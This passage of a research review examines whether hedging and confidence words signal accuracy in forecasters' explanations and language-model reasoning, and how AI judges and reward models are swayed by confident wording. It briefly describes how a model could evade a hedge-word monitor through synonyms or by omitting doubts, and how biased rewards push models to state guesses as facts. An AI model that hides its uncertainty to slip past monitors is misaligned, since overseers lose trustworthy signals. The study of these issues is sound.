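### Confidence and doubt

Two patterns that sound almost alike got weights with opposite signs for single forecasts. "Extreme Confidence", which covers statements that something "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain, had the most negative weight of all, −0.019. "Inevitable or Impossible", which covers statements that an outcome is inevitable or impossible, had a weight of +0.011.

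These findings are compatible because the regression weights each pattern by what it adds to the others. Many explanations presumably show both patterns. Among explanations that sound equally confident, those that call the outcome inevitable or impossible tended to do better. Such language is sometimes accurate. On 20 December 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks on North Korea would resume before 1 January, partly because time was running out. With less than two weeks left to bring six governments together, "practically impossible" would have been fair. The researchers had expected no overall relation for this pattern because such language can be justified or overstated.

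Expressions of doubt gave mixed results too. "Speculative Terms", which covers speculation with words like "could" and "might", had a negative weight, as the researchers predicted. But forecasters who did more "Wallowing in Uncertainty", which is when a forecaster "laments that the situation is too complex to give an accurate forecast", were slightly more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.12), although the researchers had expected it to be a bad sign. Perhaps people who admit that they can't predict something also avoid extreme probabilities, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they turn out wrong.

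A certainty count would combine both kinds of confident statement, and a hedge count might well combine both kinds of doubt. The signs in this study suggest that, in each case, the two kinds relate to accuracy in opposite ways.

### What human readers rewarded

During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The rating guide was a checklist for good forecasting that included comparison classes, updating and the use of models. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each.

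Readers' average rating of an explanation correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the forecast (0.07), compared with 0.23 for the patterns on the same explanations. The ratings correlated much more strongly with the square root of the word count (0.62), although length had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.03). Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, one of the strongest warning signs.

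These raters were experienced forecasters who had already answered the same questions, yet they still rewarded length, much as e-rater did. A program trained to imitate their ratings could match them closely while mainly rewarding long explanations full of facts. LASSO predictions from the patterns and the length correlated with the ratings at 0.74, and nothing predicted accuracy nearly as well.

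The raters were at a disadvantage, though, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and they didn't. They also agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Over a whole season, their average ratings were much more informative and correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.40. The patterns correlated at 0.50, but with only 141 forecasters, the difference could be due to chance.

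### New questions, another model and other prompts

The tournament ended in 2015, so GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the questions. GPT-4o could then have marked down explanations because they led to the wrong answer. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the old weights to 42,809 explanations from a newer study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The forecasters were different, and they gave ranges of values instead of probabilities, so the researchers had to adapt the wording of five patterns.

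The correlation was 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, only slightly lower than before. This is strong evidence that the original result didn't depend on remembered outcomes. Most detectors are not tested this well on new material, though the task was still forecasting.

Human readers did better than in the first dataset, so their poor results there can't be a general rule about human judgement. Their ratings of how helpful an explanation was had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the patterns had. For the accuracy of forecasters, the correlation was 0.33, lower than for the patterns. Length again predicted the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.53.

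Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original data gave correlations of 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. The two models' scores for the individual patterns correlated at 0.65, so the models disagreed quite often about particular explanations, but the combined score was similarly useful with either model.

Small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns or asking for "two" instead of "2", left about 90% or more of GPT-4o's scores unchanged. These percentages slightly overstate its consistency because most scores were zeros. A typical explanation showed only about 11 of the 60 patterns.

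Asking about one pattern at a time had a much larger effect, leaving only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged. When the prompt asked only whether the forecast and the reasons were misaligned, GPT-4o found clear misalignment in 497 of 500 explanations. It didn't do this when it scored all the patterns together, perhaps because the list included the opposite pattern. Anyone using such a grader would need to check the exact prompt against outcomes, since simplifying the prompt in a way that looks sensible can make the grader unreliable.

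### Forecasters who know that someone is grading their reasons

None of these forecasters tailored their reasons to GPT-4o, which didn't exist when the tournament took place. Karvetski and colleagues discuss three limitations: written reasons may not reflect how people really reached their forecasts, the findings are correlations, and the data come only from forecasting. They don't test forecasters who know that a program will score their reasoning.

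They do report an experiment in which the tournament's organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 with training scored higher than the 199 without it on five patterns, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based", but the two groups were almost equally accurate. The training wouldn't have shifted the combined score much, because only one of the five patterns counts towards it, and its weight is tiny. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn to write in a way that looks more analytical without forecasting much better.

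Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, came closer to testing people who write for a grader. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Some knew the organisers would judge them by how well their explanations followed the checklist, which starts with comparison classes.

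In the manuscript of the 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues estimated what this did to the explanations and the forecasts. For comparison, they made the same estimates for superforecasters, the top performers from earlier years, who worked together in teams:

| | Extra words | Gain in comparison-class score at equal length | Gain in standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on their explanations | 21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
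| Superforecasters | 26 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Both groups scored about the same on the word-based detector for comparison classes, but the superforecasters' gain in accuracy was almost six times as large. This shows that pressure to explain forecasts well can raise a text score as much as real skill does, with little effect on accuracy. It doesn't prove gaming, because the other group's extra comparison classes may have been real.

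Those forecasters expected people to judge them and had no program to practise on. Someone who knew the weights of the 60 patterns could do more to improve their score. They could tone down "will not", or rewrite their reasons to suit a probability they had already chosen. These changes take no more insight than adding "moreover" to an essay, and they would not make the forecast more accurate.

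## Hedging words in the reasoning of language models

Forecasters write their reasons for other people to read, whereas many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of words long, that users may never read. If a model writes there that it is stuck and must guess, then gives its answer with 95% confidence, a simple word search could flag the answer as suspect. This is easy to test on a large scale using benchmark questions with known answers.

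*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) tested it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both show their full chain of thought. The test used 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of mostly competition mathematics, and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test covering many subjects. The models got about 70% of Omni-MATH right but about 9% of HLE. Both models date from early 2025 and are far behind today's, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

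DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence on HLE differed from its actual accuracy by 78 percentage points, and Claude's by 85, so there was plenty of room for a better warning sign.

### Length, sentiment and hedges

The first candidate was the length of the chain of thought. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and by about 3% for Claude. On HLE, length had no clear relation to accuracy.

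To measure shifts in sentiment, another language model, o3-mini, rated the most positive and most negative emotions in each chain on a scale from −1 to 1 and noted which came first. The shift was the difference between the two ratings, positive if the mood improved and negative if it got worse. On Omni-MATH, accuracy peaked at a shift of about 0.1, for chains that stayed nearly neutral and ended slightly more positively than they began. On HLE, sentiment made no difference to accuracy.

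Claude's reasoning tended to become more positive in tone as it went on, while DeepSeek-R1's tended to become slightly more negative, although the two models were about equally accurate. A sentiment threshold tuned on one model would therefore work poorly on the other.

The third measure was the share of sentences with at least one hedge from a list of 42 words and phrases. Its correlations with accuracy were all negative and all small:

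| | Correlation (r) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | −0.10 | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | −0.04 | 0.2% |

The last figure is too close to zero to be evidence of any relation. The weakness on HLE is partly arithmetic, because correlations shrink when nearly every answer is wrong. If DeepSeek-R1's right and wrong answers had differed in hedging as much on HLE as on Omni-MATH, the correlation would still have been only about −0.15.

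The list of hedging words includes "would" and "should", which often express no doubt in mathematics, as in "the angles should add up to 180 degrees".

### Five warning words

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then let the data choose the words. For every word that was common enough in all four sets of chains, they calculated

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the chain contains the word}}{\text{overall accuracy}}$$

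When "guess" appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on Omni-MATH, about 30% of the answers were right, compared with 72.5% overall, a relative accuracy of 0.42. Words that went with correct answers were much harder to find. Only "so" went with higher accuracy in all four sets, and that was probably chance.

The simplest detector they built marks an answer wrong if its chain contains any of the five most harmful words. These are presumably "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved", which head their list. They tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

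| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | MCC | MCC for stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 46 of 70 | 31 of 70 | 0.215 | 0.085 |
| Omni-MATH | 317 of 517 | 160 of 517 | 0.305 | 0.065 |

The rule beats stated confidence, but the comparison was rather unfair. The paper describes the confidence method as a fixed threshold in one place and as a weighted coin toss in another. Either way, the method marked only one of the 140 HLE answers as wrong, because the models nearly always claimed to be confident. A threshold tuned to the data, such as treating anything below 95% as doubtful, might have done much better. The rule's five words were tuned to the data, apparently including the answers used for testing. The HLE test is also small, and a standard 95% interval for the rule's MCC runs from about 0.05 to 0.37.

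Real batches of answers aren't half right and half wrong. Out of 1,000 Omni-MATH answers, about 708 would be right. The rule would flag 398 answers, of which 219 would be right. Someone who followed the rule would judge 668 answers correctly, compared with about 708 for someone who trusted every answer. But the rule could still help a person decide what to check first, since 81% of the unflagged answers would be right, compared with 55% of the flagged ones. On HLE, only about 14% of the unflagged answers would be right, compared with 9% of all answers, so the rule would be a weak safety filter there.

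A small neural network that used 25 harmful words did a little better, with an MCC of 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on HLE. It reached 0.239 on Omni-MATH after training on HLE, and 0.263 on HLE after training on Omni-MATH. Adding length made the predictions worse, and adding sentiment and hedging rate didn't significantly improve them on the other benchmark. So some of the signal carries over to new questions, but this isn't a clean test, because the 25 words were chosen for their association with errors on both benchmarks.

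### Doubt, difficulty or topic

The 25 words include "four", "positions", "structure", "combination" and "per", which don't express doubt. Only "likely", "probably", "possibly" and "often" are also on the list of hedges, though "guess" and "stuck" clearly express doubt too.

The topic of the problems is a likely explanation. Both models did worst on Omni-MATH's discrete mathematics problems, which include some about counting arrangements. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of the discrete mathematics problems right and Claude 55%, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra. The chain of thought for a problem about seating four people in four positions will contain "four" and "positions" however confident the model is.

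If "position" only identified discrete mathematics questions, the published figures imply that its relative accuracy would be roughly 58/72.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 55/69.1 for Claude, or 0.80 for both. The actual values were 0.80 and 0.79. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that differences between topics are large enough to make a word look "harmful". Vanhoyweghen and colleagues similarly suggest that words such as "equation" went with right answers because the models did relatively well on HLE's mathematics questions. They also acknowledge that markers of uncertainty could just be more common in harder problems.

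For DeepSeek-R1, topic and difficulty probably can't fully explain the low accuracy associated with hedging words. "Guess" and "stuck" had relative accuracies of 0.42 and 0.51 on Omni-MATH, far below the 0.80 for its worst major topic and the 0.91 for its worst difficulty level. For Claude, the two words had relative accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78, about what discrete mathematics alone would give.

Comparing different attempts at the same question is a better way to separate these explanations. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 100 times, and left out questions where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", and "thinking" markers such as "wait" and "alternatively", relative to the length of the response. They report these counts for two smaller models trained to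 imitate DeepSeek-R1, and in both models, both kinds of words were more frequent in the wrong attempts. Topic and difficulty can't explain this, because the question is the same, so the words do carry some information about whether a particular attempt has gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the markers and got F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86. It's hard to tell from these scores how much the markers reveal about whether an attempt is right, because the paper doesn't give the share of right attempts in the test. If 76% were right, a program that called every attempt right would also score 0.86.

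Newer detectors do more than count hedging words. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares hedging words with words for checking an answer, and builds a separate dictionary for each model because a fixed list can miss a model's own phrases. A detector in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures, among other things, whether hedging increases as the reasoning proceeds. Both ideas make sense, since "maybe it's 12" is harmless if the model checks the sum in the next line and confirms it.

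### Hedges in the final answer

Most users read only a model's answer, not its reasoning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the main thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When given the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

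The wording gave little sign of this. Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or said what the model had assumed. Certainty words would not have helped either, since only 2.1% of the wrong answers sounded assertive.

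Human raters assigned these labels, so the poor result isn't due to a crude matching rule. But the raters had to make some arbitrary choices. They put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement, so an answer containing "likely" counts as unhedged. Their agreement on hedging, corrected for chance, was only 0.50 at first and became perfect after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

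It seems plausible that hedging words are more informative in the chain of thought than in the answer, but the difference may be small. When its results are converted to the same measure, the five-word rule has an AUROC of about 0.61 on HLE and 0.65 on Omni-MATH. Both are higher than 0.56, and higher than the 0.53 that Tomani and colleagues got from hedges in Llama 2's answers. But the studies used different models, questions and word lists. Sadi and colleagues also asked for concise answers and turned the models' reasoning off or down as far as it would go. A proper comparison would count the same words in the chain and in the answer for the same questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues collected both texts but report word counts only for the chain.

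Hedges in answers can be quite informative when a model uses them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a method in which a model separately states what it believes "as far as I know". The accuracy of this part depended strongly on the wording:

| Wording | Qwen: number of answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: number of answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
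| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

The first three rows are in the right order for both models. But two-thirds of Qwen's answers fall in the last row, where a word counter has nothing to count, and more than 40% of those answers are wrong.

### Explanations of classroom labels

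The best result for a word-based detector comes from a narrower task. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons and briefly explain each label. The labels included "restating" (repeating a student's words) and "pressing for reasoning" (asking a student to explain). The researchers then trained a random forest, the kind of classifier ETS used to catch BABEL essays, to predict from the words of each explanation whether the label matched the one human experts gave.

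The classifier was right on 81.1% of 6,110 held-out labels. Its other published figures imply that about 54% of the labels were correct and that its Matthews correlation coefficient was about 0.62, roughly double that of the five-word rule. The random split probably raised its scores, because four models labelled the same lessons and explanations of the same remark could appear in both the training and test data.

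Ahtisham and colleagues also used LIWC to compare the explanations. Explanations for wrong labels had more tentative words, such as "might", and more words such as "think" and "realize". Explanations for correct labels had more causal words, such as "because", at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. That difference is far too small to help judge a single explanation. If explanations average 20 words, a causal word appears in about one in 28 explanations for correct labels and one in 42 for wrong labels. There was no clear difference in the use of contrasting words such as "however".

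The researchers' main example of a telltale hedge doesn't really show Gemini hedging. Gemini explains that the teacher is clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Gemini's label was wrong, and the researchers take "might" as a sign of its uncertainty. But "might" is part of the idea the class is discussing, and Gemini describes what the teacher did without a hedge. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to be a good sign.

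Much of the classifier's success probably comes from words about content. For "restating", it learned to associate "verbatim" and "repeats" with correct labels, and "clarify" and "rephrase" with wrong ones. This follows from the definition, since a teacher who rephrases a remark isn't repeating it. In effect, the classifier checks whether the explanation fits the label, which is closer to checking the reasoning than counting hedges is.

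Word-based detection works much less well when a label's definition doesn't provide keywords. Classifiers trained for a single label had an F1 of 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" but only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning". A detector would also have to relearn its vocabulary for any other set of labels.

F1 also depended on which model wrote the explanation. It was above 0.85 for o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations will become harder to tell from right ones as models write more fluently.

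### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model doesn't have to use "perhaps" as people do for the word to be useful. It only has to use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models do this on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question again several times:

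$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{new answers that contradict the sentence}}{\text{number of new answers}}$$

They then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given hedge. Suppose sentences with "probably" have an average confidence of 0.8 on trivia questions. If the hedge keeps its meaning, the average should also be about 0.8 on other trivia questions, and ideally on legal questions too.

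On new questions from the same dataset, the averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Hedges such as "probably" also tended to go with lower confidence on datasets where the model was less accurate.

For most of the models, the ranking of the hedges was consistent across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan had included sentences without any hedge as one of the categories. With that category, the rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. So for most of the models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is much more informative than which hedge it contains. A detector that gives "possibly" and "probably" different weights will need new weights for each task.

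This test is also limited because Liu and Cohan measured the models' consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and looked only at answers, so their findings may not apply to hedges in a chain of thought.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

All these studies check the detector against the answer or the label. But a right answer can come from invalid reasoning, as in the argument that John Paul II was a pope because he lived at the Vatican. And a long calculation with one slip near the end gives a wrong answer even though almost every step is valid.

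*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often models reach the right answer with invalid reasoning, using grade-school mathematics problems where a program can check the steps. On the hardest problems, which were harder than any in the model's training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain of thought. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid chains nearly always occurred together.

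In the same study, models trained on reasoning chains swapped between unrelated problems still got 82% of familiar kinds of problem right, without ever writing a valid chain. The written argument can therefore be worthless even when the answer is right. As the paper notes, the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

A detector that predicted answers perfectly would pass every one of those invalid chains. To find out whether hedges indicate flaws in an argument, researchers would need to judge whether each step is valid and check whether hedges occur in or near the invalid steps. None of the detectors described above has been tested this way. Their MCCs and F1 scores measure how well they predict answers and labels, so these scores don't show how well the detectors grade arguments.

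### When training changes the wording

Developers often reward a reasoning model for right answers, which doesn't directly push it to use more or fewer hedges in its chain of thought. Rewarding or punishing the hedges themselves could cause problems.

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) considered seven features of reasoning that they might reward when training small open models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. They rejected uncertainty markers because a model could earn the reward by hedging excessively without reasoning any better, but they didn't train a model to test this risk. They rewarded right answers, coverage of the evidence, and reasoning that runs from the evidence to the explanation instead of uncertainty markers. A language model judged the last two of these rewarded features.

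Hedging increased anyway. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks that weren't part of its training:

| Training | Hedges per chain | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.87 | 46.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.92 | 50.6% |
| Reward for right answers, evidence and direction | 1.37 | 54.1% |

Rewarding only the answers hardly changed how much the model hedged, but with the full reward it hedged 57% more than before and was right more often. As with the two financial analysts, hedges may still mark the worse attempts of any one model while the better model hedges more overall. A detector with a threshold set before this training would have flagged the improved model more often. A language model counted the hedges, and it counted them per chain, so some of the increase could come from longer chains.

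Other methods try to make hedges match a model's actual uncertainty, rather than increase or reduce their number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to hedge any reasoning step that feels uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made hedges more faithful, though 8 to 196 of 932 test answers still scored below 0.5 for faithfulness, depending on the version of the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal, and one of its prompts has an editor vary repetitive hedges without changing the confidence they convey.

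If such training works, hedge counts could become more informative. But the information would come from whatever measure of confidence the developers used, and a monitor with access to that measure could use it directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) sets the level of hedging after the answer is finished. It gives the answer and a list of hedges to a language model, which rewrites the answer to sound as confident as the hedges imply while keeping its meaning. The same answer can therefore sound sure or doubtful without any new reasoning.

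None of these studies trained a model to avoid a detector's words and then checked whether the detector still worked. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues suggest a milder test for future work, using prompts to force a model to stop hedging. A model trained against their five-word rule could get round it by writing "difficult" instead of "hard", or by leaving out the comment and writing only its guess.

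## How judges react to hedged, confident and fluent wording

A word counter reacts to "perhaps" because it measures only wording. People and language models can interpret what an argument says, so they could in principle ignore how confident it sounds. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly by adding hedges, certainty words, emotion or padding to a text while trying to keep its content the same.

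### Persuasion and rated quality

In 2005 the psychologists Kevin Blankenship and Thomas Holtgraves published experiments on three habits that make speakers sound unsure: hedges, hesitations such as "um", and tag questions such as "isn't it?" They tested each habit separately and found that the habits generally made a message less persuasive. This finding is only about persuasiveness, because an audience that finds a hesitant speaker unconvincing may still think the reasons are good.

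Quensel, Falk and Lapesa's *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) compares persuasiveness with rated quality. The quality data are 5,300 arguments of at most 36 words from debate events. For each argument, 15 to 17 people said whether they would recommend it as it stood to a friend preparing a speech, and the score is the share who said yes. The persuasion data are 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. The comments come in pairs that answer the same post, one with a delta and one without.

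The table shows how each feature on its own relates to the two outcomes. A multiplier above 1 means a reply with more of the feature was more likely to win a delta.

| Feature | Change in rated quality (0 to 1) | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One more hedge | −0.011 | 1.030 |
| Personal story | −0.182 | 1.148 |
| Guilt or shame | −0.139 | 0.640 |
| Disgust | −0.031 | 0.751 |
| Fear | +0.056 | 1.307 |

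Hedges and personal stories were associated with lower quality ratings but greater persuasion. Each emotion in the table was linked to argument strength in the same direction in both datasets. Fear was associated with stronger arguments and disgust with weaker ones. A sentiment score would presumably count both as negative and miss this difference.

The effects are very small. Ten extra hedges would raise the chance of a delta from 50% to about 57%, and the best model of rated quality, which combined several features, accounted for only 3.96% of the variation. The result for stories is also unreliable, because only 45 of the debate arguments seemed to contain a story and the link between stories and quality turned positive once the model allowed features to interact.

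Differences in method may explain why the positive link between hedges and persuasion seems to contradict the 2005 experiments. Blankenship and Holtgraves changed the wording themselves, while Quensel and colleagues observed what people had chosen to write. The 1.030 is for a raw count of hedges, and a longer reply has room for more hedges and more reasons. Length could easily explain part of the link, as it explained much of the ratings that forecasters gave each other.

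The hedge counts also came from a word list, which produced the usual false positives. For example, it counted two hedges in "I do not believe they should be mandatory", a firm opinion about flu vaccines.

### EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test whether hedged or confident wording affects AI judges, and used it on five models that are now old. In the main test, a judge gets a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and has to say whether that answer is right. EMBER has 2,000 such answers, about 85% of them right. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a strengthening phrase such as "I am confident that" and once with a weakening phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and people checked the rewrites.

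The published results are separate for right and wrong answers. Combining them gives these accuracies:

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.7% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| People (100 answers) | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% |

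Strengthening phrases made little difference to the judges' accuracy and, if anything, lowered it. Weakening phrases greatly reduced the accuracy of two of the five judges. When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions but only 73.7% of the weakened ones, even though it was given the reference answer.

GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they contained a hedge (88.6% against 82.1%). It was treating doubt as a reason to mark an answer wrong. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on what share of the answers are wrong. If four in five of GPT-4's answers had been wrong, hedges would have raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 56% to 79%, and a strong bias against hedges would have looked like good judgement.

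Some of the weakening phrases express more doubt than "perhaps". One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A strict grader might take that as a refusal. The human graders seem to have disregarded such openings, since their accuracy hardly changed.

The human result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Three people graded each version of the 100 answers, so the fall from 87.3% to 87.0% is a single judgement out of 300. A sample this small can't rule out a real shift of several points. The graders also had the reference answers, so they mostly had to compare two answers. People who can't check an answer, as debate judges often can't, may rely much more on how sure the speaker sounds.

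In EMBER's other test, the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly in 93.3% of cases when both answers were plain. This fell to 88.3% when only the right answer had a hedge, and rose to 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama 3 8B, the same figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%, so it did slightly worse than chance when only the right answer had a hedge.

In a final experiment, Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no indication of which, if either, was right. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced that to 22.8%.

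Yet hedges had lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by only about one point in the main test, probably because it had a reference answer there. When it compared the two models, the answers in many pairs were presumably both right or both wrong, so they differed only in wording. A judge that seems unaffected by hedges when it has an answer key can therefore still produce rankings that depend on them.

### Newer judges

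Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran the closest newer test. They started with pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model took the confident wording out of the better response and put some into the worse one, as in "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." The researchers then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

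| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Four models fine-tuned as judges | 26.3% to 68.4% |

General-purpose models from 2025 were much harder to sway than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four specialised judges did badly, and three of them did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning a model on examples of good and bad answers may train it to treat confident wording as a sign of quality, a spurious cue like the word "not" that BERT relied on.

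Some of these changes are probably noise, because a judge that rates two responses about equally may reverse its verdict after any edit. Across all twelve biases Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong but also 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, a loss of 21.5 points. The improvement since GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore probably larger than it appears in the table.

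However, the researchers dropped every rewritten pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice no longer matched the human one. They meant to remove rewrites that had changed the content, but this would also have removed pairs where the new wording led Gemini to the wrong choice. Judges that resemble Gemini would then seem less affected by wording than they are.

Explicit admissions of doubt are a harder test than a missing "undoubtedly". Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried them on five reward models, which give each answer a single score that developers use to train other models. The direct version of an answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would rank the four possibilities like this:

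$$\text{right, direct} \;\ge\; \text{right, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong, direct}$$

All five reward models reversed the end of this ranking, scoring the same wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When the right answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. Two of the five were Skywork models that had done well in the test by Zhou and colleagues, where confident wording reversed only 6.3% and 7.0% of their correct verdicts.

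Training a model with a score that favors confident wording is a bigger problem than a biased grade, because it teaches the model to state its guesses as facts. Readers could then rely less on its hedges to decide which answers to check.

Fein and colleagues could partly correct the problem without retraining. Inside a reward model, a long list of numbers *h* represents each answer. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction *p* in which hedging moves an answer. Scaling *p* to length 1, they removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

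$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Every model then became more tolerant of hedged right answers. Each model still preferred direct answers on questions it had originally got right, but now preferred hedged answers on questions it had got wrong. This is roughly the desired pattern, and it suggests that the models could already distinguish doubtful answers to some extent, but a simple bias against hedging had masked this ability.

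This dislike of hedging could hurt job candidates. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave a Llama 70B model hedged and confident versions of interview answers with identical technical content. The model rated candidates' understanding lower when they hedged.

### Emotion, citations and padding in 2026

None of these studies tested hedges on the strongest models of late 2026. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested other kinds of wording on such models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran the same tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so readers can see what has changed in two years.

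They also allowed for noise by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on a plain repeat from the share that changed after an edit. By this measure, swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for any of the 2026 models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 language models tended to judge the better answer less favorably when it was padded. Fein and colleagues found the same overcorrection in several recent reward models, which sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Both reactions let length outweigh quality, so neither would help a student whose argument needs the space. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) calls stronger judges "less biased, not unbiased" after comparing them with weaker ones on the effects of padding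 and order.

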